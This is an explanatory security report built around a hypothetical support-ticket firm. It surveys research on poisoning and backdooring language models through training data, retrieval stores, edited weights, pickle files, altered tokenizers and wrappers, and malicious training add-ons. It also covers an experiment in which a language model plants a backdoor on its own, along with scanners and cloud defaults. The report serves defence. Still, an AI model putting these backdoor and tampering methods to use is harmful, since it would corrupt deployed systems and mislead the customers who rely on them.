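The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poison affected it at least as strongly. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size. The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered much more than their share of the data.

The same pattern held for a different behaviour. Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, was trained from the halfway point of its original training to switch from English to German after a trigger. As the poisoned share varied from 0.1% to 5%, success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

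### The fine-tuning experiments

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned finished models, which is closer to what the ticket firm does. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples they needed. They fitted an equation to the results:

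success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the number of examples in the dataset and β is the number of poisoned ones. For a success rate of 80%, the equation gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other equations would fit the same results, so these figures indicate the trend but shouldn't be used as a threshold.

They repeated the German experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Reaching 80% success took 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning backdoors, similarly concludes from earlier work that a few tens of examples are often enough.

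Training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the model's weights, made a large difference. Lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth of its value on GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. The poison's position also mattered. When all of it came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed eventually removed almost all of its effect. The attack worked best when the poison was spread evenly through the data. Training programs usually shuffle their examples, so an intruder in the ticket bucket wouldn't need to arrange this.

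The researchers acknowledge that they tested only a few simple behaviours, in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and did not show that a backdoor from early training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic adds that earlier studies found it harder to make a model write insecure code or ignore its safety training than to make it produce gibberish.

### What 250 documents would mean for the ticket firm

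The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens that the largest model was trained on. If an intruder poisoned 250 of the firm's 50,000 tickets, that would be 0.5% of them.

The second share is about 3,000 times the first, but it is measured in tickets and the first in tokens. The poisoned documents in the study averaged 1,680 tokens, and most support tickets are probably shorter. If the firm's tickets averaged 300 tokens, the dataset would hold 15 million tokens, and the study's 420,000 tokens of poison would equal nearly 3% of it.

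The main finding was that the poisoned share of the data hardly matters, so the firm's small dataset should make its model only a little easier to poison than one trained on a large dataset, not 3,000 times easier. The finding is still worrying for the firm because a person could write 250 tickets in a week, and a language model could write them in minutes.

Whether 250 would be enough depends on what the attacker wants. Gibberish is an easy goal because the model only has to stop making sense. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried the harder task of planting a backdoor that would make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands.

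They tested two kinds of trigger. One was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing "anthropic", which might come up in ordinary work on that company's machines. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the path trigger worked on the largest model for 92.7% of test requests and the rare string for 10.5%. The team counted a request as a success if the agent obeyed at least once in 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower.

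They then reduced the poison for the rare string to 2,500 documents, and success fell to 1.4%. Those documents were shorter than the ones in the gibberish study and came to about 500,000 tokens, so the two attacks used similar amounts of text, yet only the gibberish attack worked reliably. Timing may explain part of the difference, because Hu and colleagues tested their agents after further clean training, while the gibberish team tested its models before any. The 1.4% also comes from a single training run. Still, it is good evidence that 250 documents are not enough for every attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise notes that the gibberish result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

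For an intruder who simply wants to make a model worse, the share matters after all. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether some of the data was corrupt, and compared how well they predicted clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the corrupt share:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the corrupt share, Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, and C and a are constants for a given model at a given point in training. The team proves that the exponent a would normally be 2 if the model responded smoothly to the poison, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. In the models they trained, the exponents weren't whole numbers and varied with the model's size and the length of training. They hypothesize that this is due to the outsized effect of rare examples. More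 clean data dilutes this kind of attack whatever the exponent.

A false answer without a trigger is probably somewhere in between. Suppose 2,000 of the firm's tickets concern refunds, and the staff replies all give the correct phone number. If the intruder adds 250 tickets with a fraudulent number, the correct one still appears eight times as often, and the model will probably keep giving it to most customers. If the 250 invented tickets included a rare trigger phrase, no genuine ticket would contradict them. An intruder who wants every customer to get the wrong number would do better to edit the 2,000 genuine replies.

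### Bucket access compared with the public web

| | Poisoning through the public web | Write access to the bucket |
|---|---|---|
| Effort to get 250 documents in | Comments on about 190,000 pages, at the rate Graf and colleagues measured | 250 uploads |
| Knowledge of the other data | Partial at best, unless the dataset is public | Complete, if the intruder can also read the bucket |
| Control over labels or replies | None in the image attack that Carlini and colleagues describe | Full, if the intruder can overwrite files |
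| Removing genuine examples | Not possible in that attack | Possible, if the intruder can overwrite or delete files |
| Traces in the owner's systems | None that set the poison apart from other web text | Log entries and changed hashes, if the owner keeps them |

Graf and colleagues put the number of pages at between 100,000 and a million, which allows for a lower survival rate than they measured. They consider this feasible with software that posts comments automatically. It would still be a considerable campaign, and the attacker couldn't know which comments had got through. A writable bucket gives attackers direct access to the data, and Anthropic argues that lack of access already limited them more than the number of documents they could insert.

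An intruder who can read the tickets can also choose poisoned examples to suit that data. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) tests ways to select a fixed number of poisoned examples. In one experiment, the researchers trained a shopping agent to buy a particular expensive item whenever a user asked for sneakers. Their method repeatedly fine-tunes and tests the model, so an intruder would need a copy of the original model and some computing power. Both are easy to get if the ticket firm started from a model that anyone can download.

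In all their experiments, Souly, Graf, Hu and their colleagues added poison and left the clean examples in place, so the results don't show how much an intruder gains by deleting examples that contradict the poison. Deletion seems likely to help most when the attacker wants the model to give false answers, because the genuine examples train it to give correct ones.

The intruder's changes are also easier to discover than poisoned text from the web. An altered ticket no longer matches its earlier hash, and a storage log can record who changed it. Poison from the web is already in the text when a company collects it, so hashes made then will match the poisoned version.

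### Document stores that a model searches

Many AI assistants search a store of documents before they answer and pass what they find to the model along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose the ticket firm's assistant looks up help articles in a bucket. If an intruder changes the phone number in the article on refunds, the false number can reach customers as soon as the search system picks up the new version, even if the firm never trains a new model.

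*TRIS* (2026) measures how many planted documents such an attack needs. The test used 100 questions from Natural Questions, a standard collection of search queries, and gave the model 50 documents for each. The attack never worked with one planted document per question, but it succeeded for 47% of questions with two and 66% with five. In a smaller test of 25 questions, adding more brought no further gain, with success rates of about 50% for between 6 and 20 planted documents.

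*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites a higher success rate, more than 90%, for PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack that used five planted documents per question. Such results probably depend a good deal on how many genuine documents the model reads alongside the planted ones.

These attackers could only add documents, but the intruder in the firm's bucket can also change or delete the genuine article. One edit might therefore be enough, even though one planted document failed in the test.

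Planted documents that push the same false answer tend to resemble one another, which can help a defender find them. *GuardRAG* (2026) compared planted and genuine documents across three attacks and three datasets. In 896 of 900 cases, the planted documents were on average closer in meaning to each other than to the genuine ones. The filter that *TRIS* proposes held the attack's success rate to 10% or less. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) found that planting fewer documents makes detection harder but also weakens the attack. A filter that looks for clusters would have little to detect if the intruder had edited a single genuine article.

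### Whether filtering and later training remove the poison

There is some evidence that filters will catch most of the poison and that later training will undo the rest. Some developers now use a language model to rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removes gibberish and other unnatural poison, but that about two-thirds of planted false claims survive, presumably because they read like ordinary statements.

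Hu and colleagues had their best results with poisoned documents that stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software change. With the path trigger, these documents succeeded for 92.7% of requests, while documents that imitated conversations in which an agent obeyed the trigger succeeded for only 3.2%. A filter that looks for odd strings or fake conversations would therefore miss the more effective version.

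A filter also has to be very thorough when the attacker needs so few documents. In the gibberish study, a filter that caught 60% of the 250 documents would have left 100, too few for the attack to work. But if the attacker had planted 2,500, a filter that caught 90% would still have left 250, which was enough.

The evidence is mixed on whether later training removes a backdoor. Souly and colleagues almost eliminated the German backdoor from Pythia by training it on a further 2,000 examples that answered German questions in English. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. In both cases the researchers knew which behaviour to correct, but a firm unaware of the poisoning would not.

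Graf's team used poison without a trigger to nudge models to favour one company over a rival, such as Airbus over Boeing or the reverse. Ordinary instruction training, which did not target this bias, left about 40% of the effect in their smallest model and less than 15% in one with 709 million parameters. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, by contrast, the path trigger succeeded for 92.0% of requests after the agents had trained on example answers, 91.3% after training on people's preferences between answers, and 92.7% after practice on real tasks. Its success rate also rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest.

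The different goals probably explain much of this. Ordinary training data contains plenty of text that can shift a general preference, but it is unlikely to include the trigger followed by a normal response, which would help correct the backdoor. Later training can weaken poison, but a developer can't safely assume it will remove a backdoor.

Auditors can also test the finished model for signs of poisoning. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a method that detected 61 to 64 of 108 poisoned models, depending on the run, when auditors already knew which task to examine. It found 45 to 49 of the 53 models with strong backdoors, but only about a third of those with 10 poisoned examples, which were the hardest to detect. It also wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

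Fine-tuning on the tickets is the last training the ticket firm's model gets. The original model's developer did the safety training earlier, so no later stage would weaken what an intruder added. The firm could train the model further on a small set of tickets that someone had read and checked, but that would help only if the intruder couldn't write to that set too.

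## What an attacker can do with write access to model files

An intruder who can write to the support-ticket firm's weights bucket can change the finished model directly. They can prepare an altered model on their own computer, test it there and upload it once it works.

An attacker with write access to model files can hide code in them to run on the machine that loads the model, or change the weights so that the model answers differently. They can also leave the weights alone and change a smaller file that the serving machine uses with them, such as the tokenizer. A defence against one of these attacks often does not stop the others.

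### Files that run code when a machine loads them

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides model formats into data-based formats, which hold only values in a fixed layout, and code-based formats, which hold instructions for rebuilding the model. Pickle is the most familiar code-based format. When a program loads a pickle file, Python carries out the instructions in order. Most of them create ordinary objects such as lists, but some can fetch a Python function and call it with values from the file. Developers rely on this to rebuild complicated models, but an attacker can use it to call a function that runs commands on the machine that loads the file.

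Python runs these instructions while it is still rebuilding the model, so checking the finished model is too late to stop them. When Unit 42 swapped a model during its upload to Google's Vertex AI, the planted code ran before the serving software checked what kind of object it was loading.

The planted code has the same permissions as the program that loaded the file. On a rented machine, it can usually also get the role's credentials from the metadata service. In Unit 42's test, the stolen credentials let the team list the datasets and tables in the victim's BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, and read logs about Google's own serving machines. If the ticket firm's serving machine had the broad role that can write to both buckets, an intruder who could at first write only to the weights bucket could then alter the tickets. The intruder could also keep the firm's weights in the altered file,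 so the model's replies would stay normal.

Some attackers publish such files. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three public sites between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 on that site. In 22 of them, the harmful code ran during loading, and in the other 19 it ran only when a program used the model. One upload was presented as a language model that needs about 300 MB of weights, but its weights file was 10.2 kB and contained a command that gave the attacker remote control. It had 108 downloads in the three days before they flagged it.

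Pickle is also still common in ordinary models. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%). The most popular of these came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million monthly downloads. The models that Microsoft's researchers left open to overwriting also used a pickle-based format.

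### Changing the weights

An attacker can plant a backdoor in the weights without adding any code. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, tested whether a language model could plant one on its own. Their target models labelled reviews as positive or negative. The goal was to make a model label positive reviews negative whenever a section sign (§) stood alone after "Sentiment:", and to leave every other label unchanged.

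The editor was DeepSeek Flash, an inexpensive language model. It received a copy of the target model, a written description of the goal and about 770 labelled reviews. It could inspect the weights, test the model and write changes, but it couldn't train the model, and nobody told it which weights to change. The team ran the editor 18 times on three open models with 0.8 to 3 billion parameters, using film reviews from IMDb or business reviews from Yelp. They then loaded each edited model afresh, with the original tokenizer and code, so any change in behaviour had to come from the weights.

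| Measure | Average over 18 runs |
|---|---|
| Positive reviews called negative after the trigger | 99.2% |
| The same, on the kind of review not used for the edit | 97.6% |
| Change in accuracy on ordinary reviews | +0.3 percentage points |
| Largest rise in errors after a string resembling the trigger | 3.7 percentage points |
| Time for the edit | 16.5 minutes |
| Cost of using the editor | $1.74 |

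Before the edits, the section sign had flipped the classification of 0.7% to 5.1% of positive reviews. The editor changed 6,144 weights in one Llama model, or 0.0005% of the total. Scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions stayed within 1.7 points of the originals, so a firm that checked its model only with standard tests would have seen nothing unusual.

These were small models choosing between two words, which is much easier than writing a reply with a particular fraudulent phone number. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model from OpenAI, edited targets including small image classifiers. The experiment shows that such edits are possible, but not how often a new attempt would succeed.

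Researchers had planted backdoors by editing weights before, but they had to work out where and how to make the changes. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, BadEdit, that needed only about 15 examples and worked on models with up to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor survived later fine-tuning. According to the survey, it remains unclear how well the method works for more complex kinds of writing.

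An intruder who wanted the ticket firm's model to give a false refund number would probably find ordinary fine-tuning easier. They could download the model, train it on invented tickets and upload the result. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, a few dozen poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor, even when the model also trained on thousands of clean ones. Here the intruder would choose all the examples, so no genuine replies would contradict the false number. Besides write access, they would need either read access or a public copy of the model the firm started from.

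### Changing the files around the weights

An intruder can change the replies customers get from a language model without altering its weights, by editing the tokenizer, configuration file or wrapper code. The tokenizer turns the customer's question into numbers for the model and turns the model's output back into text. The configuration file supplies settings, and the wrapper code builds the prompt and formats the reply.

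Suppose the ticket firm's tokenizer handles each digit separately, and an intruder swaps the entries for 3 and 7 with each other. The model still produces the same token IDs for the refund line's phone number, but the customer sees the number with those digits exchanged. The swap would also garble other numbers the model had learned, so staff would probably notice. An intruder who can change the wrapper code can avoid this by having it search each finished reply for the refund number and replace only that number.

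Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested this kind of tampering on fifteen language and image-reading models, including ones available only through a company's online service. They changed the wrapper and its configuration file. Their wrapper altered replies only if two checks succeeded:

1. A hidden marker in the wrapper had to match a value in the configuration file. The calculation used a secret key.
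2. The wrapper's text had to match a hash in the same file.

The reply was changed only if both checks passed, which is what "conjunctive" means here. Because the trigger is split between two files, each file looks harmless when read on its own.

The researchers assume that the attacker can publish or modify these files somewhere developers trust, and that a developer then uses them. The secret key also has to reach the machine separately, for example through an environment variable, which is hard to arrange for an attacker who only publishes files. An intruder who can already edit the firm's wrapper could make a simpler change that needs no key.

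The two checks worked as designed every time. In the five models tested most closely, the altered text, which was deliberately harmless (such as a banner at the top of the reply), appeared in 91% to 100% of cases. The wrapper could add a banner or disclaimer to every reply, but attempts to reorder recommendations worked in only 17% of cases because many replies contained no suitable list. The extra checks added less than 0.5% to the response time on average.

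The researchers then tried four defences, and the altered text still appeared in 68% to 82% of cases. One defence was to sign the weights and software packages but not the wrapper or configuration. It isn't clear why this lowered the rate at all, since the signature didn't cover the files that changed, so the exact reductions are weak evidence. Signing detects changes to the files it covers, so the altered wrapper will fail the check if the signature covers every file in the bundle and the machine verifies it before loading.

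Arif and colleagues assumed that the attacker couldn't run arbitrary code on the victim's machine. That assumption would not hold for the ticket firm if it stores its loading code in the weights bucket, because an intruder who edits that code can run commands on the serving machine, just as they could with a pickle file.

### Tampering with the software that trains the model

An attacker can also alter weights during training, even if the tickets and the firm's own code are sound. Training programs use add-on libraries to run faster on particular chips, and some of these can read and change the model's numbers. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious add-on for ONNX Runtime, a program for training and running models.

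The main attack assumes that the victim installs the add-on, perhaps from a public package collection because it promises faster training, and that the attacker can slip at least one marked image into the training data. The mark is a secret pattern, too faint for a person to notice, that the attacker puts in the image and the add-on detects.

When the add-on finds the pattern in an image, it removes the pattern, repeats the image in 200 further batches of training data and multiplies the image's effect on the weights by five. One image therefore has roughly the influence of a thousand. The add-on works with any trigger the image contains, so the attacker can choose the trigger separately.

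The tests used image classifiers and three standard image datasets. A single poisoned image made the backdoor work more than 97% of the time when the add-on was present. Two ordinary poisoning methods without the add-on worked only 0.9% and 10.1% of the time on one of the datasets, even when 0.5% of the images were poisoned.

The add-on could also steal the settings used for training, such as the learning rate, which may take developers weeks of computing time to find. It hid them in the finished weights or taught a language model to reveal them through agreed code words. The team recovered the settings without error in all 19 combinations of model and dataset it tried.

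Five malware scanners found nothing suspicious in the add-on, because their public rules didn't cover this kind of attack. A signature on the package would prove who published it, but not what it does to a model. The attack depends heavily on the training software, since ONNX Runtime gives add-ons unusually wide access and PyTorch gives them less. The backdoor results come from image classifiers, so they don't show that one poisoned ticket would be enough to corrupt the firm's language model.

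If the ticket firm's cluster used such an add-on, its training job would save the backdoored weights itself. A hash calculated afterwards would match them, because the tampering would have happened before the file was saved.

### An approved version number on an altered file

Many model registry entries give only the location of the weights, so an intruder can replace the file there without changing the entry. A registry may therefore fail to reveal an overwritten file, even if it lists which version the firm approved and who approved it.

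Suppose the ticket firm approves and deploys version 7 of its model on Monday. An intruder overwrites the weights on Wednesday, and the serving machine restarts on Friday.

| Day | Registry entry | File in the weights bucket | What customers receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Version 7, approved | The model the firm tested | Replies from the tested model |
| Wednesday | Version 7, approved | The intruder's model | Replies from the tested model, which is still in the machine's memory |
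| Friday | Version 7, approved | The intruder's model | Replies from the intruder's model |

On Friday the machine looks up the approved version in the registry, gets the usual location and loads whatever file is there. If a customer complains about a strange phone number, an engineer who checks the registry will find no new release since Monday. The test results stored with version 7 will still be good, but they came from the original file, which the intruder has overwritten. Going back to version 6 would help only if the intruder hadn't overwritten that file too.

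To prevent this, the firm would have to restrict who can write to the bucket, or record a hash with each version and have the serving machine check the hash before loading the model. Tighter permissions on the registry wouldn't prevent it, as IBM showed when it replaced a model on SageMaker.

Some services copy the model files, so later tampering with the original does not change the copy. In Unit 42's test of a swapped upload, for example, Vertex AI read the uploaded file within seconds. An owner needs to know whether the registry keeps its own copy or fetches the file again at each deployment. If it keeps a copy, the model's safety depends on who can access that copy.

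### How one hostile model reached others on Vertex AI

In November 2024, The Hacker News (2024) reported on two flaws that researchers at Unit 42 had found in Vertex AI. One of them let a hostile model copy every other model that its owner had deployed in the same project. Unit 42's *ModeLeak* describes how the team did this in its own test environment:

1. The researchers exported an ordinary model. Its files included a setting that named the packaged software for serving it.
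2. They altered that software so that it would give them remote control, and imported the model again.
3. When they deployed the model, they gained control of a program running under a Google service account.
4. That account could see the other deployments, and the team used it to download their software packages.
5. It could also read the storage buckets that held the deployed models, so the team copied those too.

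The copies included adapters, the extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a language model. Google's web page didn't let customers export these models, but the files were readable in the bucket. If the ticket firm had tried out a stranger's model in the same project as its own, the stranger could have copied what the firm's model had learned from the 50,000 tickets.

The altered serving software ran the team's code regardless of the format of the weights, so the team didn't need a pickle file for this.

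The service account could only read, and Google's system blocked the researchers when they tried to create, change or delete things in the cluster. The flaw allowed theft from neighbouring models, but Unit 42 didn't show that one hostile model could alter another.

The other flaw gave an attacker much more power to tamper. Anyone with permission to create a custom training job could run code under a different Google account, which could create, delete, read and write any storage bucket in the project. A contractor who was only supposed to start training jobs could have used that account to rewrite the firm's tickets or any weights the firm kept in those buckets. Unit 42 reports that it read and exported data this way but doesn't describe changing any.

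Unit 42 and SC Media's *Google fixes 2 Vertex AI flaws that could lead to privilege escalation* both say Google fixed the two flaws, but neither explains what Google changed. The fix may have been narrow, because Unit 42 could again read models from other deployments, through a service account of the same name, when it tested a swapped upload in 2026. Unit 42 doesn't mention any new limit on what that account can read.

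Unit 42 recommends keeping test models separate from live ones and letting very few people deploy models to the live environment. The ticket firm would then test any model it downloads from a public site in a separate project. A hostile model could still compromise the test project, but there should be much less there to steal.

### What safetensors prevents

Safetensors stores the weights as numbers, along with a description of how to arrange them. The format has no instructions for calling Python functions, so loading a file doesn't let an attacker run code the way pickle does. For a firm that uses pickle, switching is probably the simplest way to make its model files safer.

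The safetensors format doesn't limit which numbers a file can contain, so the models that Liu and colleagues edited would behave the same way if someone saved them in that format. The format also doesn't cover the tokenizer, the settings or the wrapper, which are usually separate files.

| What the intruder changes | Does safetensors prevent it? | Would a scanner for harmful code find it? |
|---|---|---|
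| Adds code to a weights file | Yes, if the machine refuses pickle files | Often, but not reliably |
| Changes the weights | No | No |
| Changes the tokenizer or configuration | No | Usually not |
| Changes the wrapper code | No | Only if it also examines the wrapper |

The condition in the first row matters because common loading software accepts both safetensors and pickle files. If the ticket firm saves its weights as safetensors but its serving program still accepts pickle, an intruder with write access to the bucket might be able to substitute a pickle file. The firm has to change the loading program's settings as well as the files.

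Some models won't load without pickle. For these, a firm can use a restricted loader, such as the one built into PyTorch, which allows only functions on an approved list. PickleBall, a research tool, builds a separate approved list for each software library. It blocked all 84 malicious files in its test collection, but Ali and Case report that it also blocked 51 of 252 harmless ones. An engineer whose harmless model is blocked may well turn the protection off to get it running.

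### How many malicious files scanners miss

Model scanners examine a file before anyone loads it. Most compare the functions it calls with lists of dangerous or permitted functions. Ali and Case tested four scanners on the 41 malicious models from Hugging Face and on an older collection of 84 malicious and 252 harmless files.

| Scanner | Missed, of 41 malicious models from 2026 | Missed, of 84 older malicious files | False alarms, of 252 harmless files |
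|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 29 (71%) | 9 (11%) | 16 (6%) |
| PickleScan | 18 (44%) | 5 (6%) | 16 (6%) |
| Fickling | 8 (20%) | 82 (98%) | 252 (100%) |
| ModelAudit | 3 (7%) | 2 (2%) | 91 (36%) |

The results vary so much partly because each scanner can read only some file types. Fickling did fairly well on the newer models, many of which were plain pickle files, but it couldn't read the PyTorch archives in the older collection.

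The older files came from *PickleBall* (2025), which introduced the restricted loader of the same name. It also found that ModelScan missed nine of them, but it recorded no false alarms. Ali and Case may have used a newer version of the scanner. At least one of the 84 files was harmless, so every scanner's true miss rate on that collection is slightly lower than the table suggests.

The figures for the 41 newer models need more caution. Ali and Case found those models with their own tool, ModelShield, which runs a model in isolation and records what it does to the machine. A malicious model that ModelShield missed but another scanner caught would not be among the 41, which makes the other scanners look worse. To check for this, the researchers ran the four scanners on 10,000 of the models. The scanners flagged 565 in total, only eight of which were malicious. ModelShield had found five of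 those eight.

The other 557 alarms were false. A person would have had to examine about 70 flagged models to find each malicious one, and people who get that many false alarms tend to stop checking carefully.

Observing a model as it runs produces fewer false alarms but misses malicious code that does nothing harmful during the test. ModelShield flagged none of the 252 harmless files but missed 37 of the 84 malicious ones. In 23 of those 37, the planted code ran but only did something harmless, such as printing a message. ModelTracer, which also observes models as they run, missed 40 of the 84 in the *PickleBall* study.

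Qin and colleagues had better results with DITTO, their own scanner, which follows a pickle file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones and uses a language model to judge their purpose. It caught all 92 malicious files in their collection and raised false alarms on 0.7% of the harmless ones. Most of those 92 files came from the older collection, so this result is promising but is weaker evidence of how well DITTO would detect newly made attacks.

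Safety labels on public model-sharing sites are only as reliable as the scanners that produce them. Hugging Face had marked 21 files as unsafe among the popular models that Qin and colleagues examined, but all 21 were harmless. Marking a malicious file as safe is more dangerous. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that Hugging Face displayed "Safe" for malicious test files in a format that none of its scanners could read.

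If the ticket firm scans version 7 on Monday and an attacker replaces the file on Wednesday, Monday's scan won't catch harmful code in the replacement. The serving machine would have to scan the file again before loading the model on Friday.

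## What cloud providers advise and which settings they have changed

An intruder who can't write to the support-ticket firm's buckets or run code on its machines has few ways left to tamper with its model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft publish advice on keeping intruders out. Since 2023, each has also given new customers some protections that are already turned on, which owners previously had to find themselves.

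The table matches each kind of failure with a control and shows whether that control is on by default. A dash means the provider's documents on these defaults name no specific control, although the provider may still offer one.

| Failure | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bucket | Block Public Access: on for new buckets | Limit on sharing outside the organisation: on for new organisations | Block on anonymous access: on for new storage accounts |
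| Over-broad link | – | – | Limit on how long links last: off |
| Predictable bucket name | Affected services avoid a name that someone else has taken: automatic | Ownership check in the Vertex AI library: on from version 1.148.0 | – |
| Open notebook | – | – | Login for Azure Machine Learning: on; block on public network access: off |
| Root access | Root on SageMaker notebook machines: allowed by default | – | Azure Machine Learning gives customers full access to the operating system |
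| Over-broad default role | The customer sets each role's permissions | No automatic Editor role: on for new organisations | A separate identity for each program: off |
| Open job API | Firewall: the customer configures it | – | Private network: off |

Public buckets are the only failure here that all three providers now block by default, and they do so only for recently created resources.

### How blocks on public access work

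A storage account can collect many access rules over the years, written by different people. Blocking public access overrides any rule that allows it. On Azure, the owner sets this block once for the whole storage account. Microsoft explains that every request for a file then needs authorization, whatever the individual container's setting.

On S3, the block also applies to new policies. If an engineer at the ticket firm tries to attach a policy that opens the weights bucket to everyone, S3 rejects it with an error, according to AWS's *Heads-Up*. She would have to remove the block first, which takes a separate permission, so the firm can let engineers edit bucket policies but allow only one or two administrators to remove the block.

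New S3 buckets also ignore ACLs unless the owner turns them back on. AWS believes that most applications need neither public buckets nor ACLs.

Google Cloud lists seven rules that it applies when a customer creates an organisation, the top level of an account, which contains all its projects. One rule limits sharing to people and programs in a particular organisation. The group allUsers belongs to no organisation, so this rule should stop most public buckets, even though the list doesn't include public access prevention. Another rule turns off ACLs on individual files in buckets.

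None of these blocks applies to SAS tokens, such as the link that Microsoft's researchers published.

### Shorter links, and links tied to a person

The owner of an Azure storage account can set an upper limit on how long its SAS tokens last. According to Microsoft's *Configure an expiration policy for shared access signatures*, anyone who creates a token that exceeds the limit sees a warning, and Azure can log each use of that token if the owner has turned on logging. Microsoft writes that owners can use the limit to "recommend or enforce" a maximum, but a person who sees the warning can still create the token. The warning might have prompted the researcher who chose an expiry date thirty years away to reconsider.

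If Azure has no creation date for an account's keys, the owner has to replace them before setting the limit, and replacing them disables every link signed with the old keys. An account that uses Microsoft's Azure File Sync also can't follow the advice to keep links to an hour, because File Sync needs links that last at least three days.

A stronger control makes the storage account reject any request authorised with the account key and accept only secured requests authorised through Entra ID, Microsoft's login service. This would have made the researchers' link useless, because it was signed with the account key. Microsoft notes that storage accounts accept the key by default.

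The owner can still share files through a User Delegation SAS, which can grant only permissions that its creator has. Microsoft says the link can also be limited to files whose names start with a chosen prefix, so the ticket firm could give a contractor access to one month of tickets instead of the whole container.

Some of Microsoft's recommendations on SAS links conflict. In 2023 it advised owners to connect each link to a stored policy so that they could cancel it. It also recommends User Delegation SAS as the safest kind, but Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature* states that stored policies don't work with that kind. They also don't work with an Account SAS, the kind the researchers used. An owner therefore has to choose between a link they can cancel through a policy and one that doesn't use the account key. The second is probably safer for most purposes, because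 it expires within a week even if everyone forgets about it.

All these links still work for anyone who gets hold of them. *Restrict usage of user delegation SAS to an Entra ID identity* (ellievail, 2026), a post on Microsoft's storage blog, announced a preview of a link that only one named person or program can use, after logging in. A stranger who found such a link on GitHub couldn't use it. It wouldn't have suited the Microsoft researchers, though, because they wanted to share models with people they didn't know.

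### Private networks for notebooks and clusters

Microsoft's security baseline for Azure Machine Learning lists the service's protections, along with whether each is on by default and who has to configure it. The service requires a login through Entra ID by default, so a customer can't leave it open to everyone by forgetting to set a password. Encryption is also on by default. Private networking is off by default, and so is the setting that blocks connections from the public internet.

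A private network changes who can even attempt to connect:

1. The customer creates a virtual network, a closed network inside the cloud, and puts the notebook machine and the cluster in it.
2. The customer gives the storage account and the machine-learning service private endpoints, which are addresses that only machines on that network can reach.
3. The customer turns off public access to both, so that they refuse connections from anywhere else.

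With private networking, the storage account would refuse a connection from a thief outside the network, even if the thief had copied valid credentials from the notebook role. An intruder running commands on the notebook machine would still get through, because that machine is inside the network.

The baseline matters less for software that customers install themselves. If the ticket firm runs Jupyter or Ray on an ordinary rented machine, the login for Azure Machine Learning doesn't protect it. By default, Azure's network firewall blocks incoming traffic unless it comes from the same virtual network or from Azure's load balancers, which spread requests over several machines. Someone at the firm would have to add a rule before a stranger could reach Ray's job API. After that, the cluster would check who was calling only if the firm used Ray's own token authentication.

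According to the baseline, Microsoft releases new system images for notebook machines every month, but machines that are already running don't get them. Microsoft recommends replacing an older machine by deleting it and creating a new one.

### Roles with fewer permissions

Google Cloud creates default service accounts for programs to run under. In older organisations, these accounts automatically received the Editor role, which lets them create and delete resources in most Google Cloud services. An intruder on a notebook machine whose service account had this role could probably have changed both the tickets and the model.

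New organisations no longer make this grant. De Burgh and Kapoor (2024), in *Introducing stronger default Org Policies for our customers*, explain that several services, including Google Kubernetes Engine, rely on Compute Engine's default service account. Tenable found that 77% of the organisations using Vertex AI notebooks had at least one notebook that used this account. De Burgh and Kapoor recommend creating a dedicated service account for each application and giving it only the roles it needs.

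The rule stops only the automatic grant. If the ticket firm starts a notebook in a new organisation, the default account has no role, so it can't read the ticket bucket and the data scientist's first cell fails. An engineer in a hurry could fix that by giving the account the Editor role by hand, and it would then have the same access the automatic grant used to give. Google later added a rule that blocks this manual grant too. Google Cloud's *IAM release notes* date the later rule to 9 December 2024 and describe it as something customers can use, so it appears to be optional.

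Google's defaults for new organisations also stop users from creating long-lived keys for service accounts. This keeps users from leaving such keys in notebooks, where an intruder could find them. Programs have to use temporary credentials instead, such as those from the metadata service.

### Rules that forbid unsafe settings everywhere

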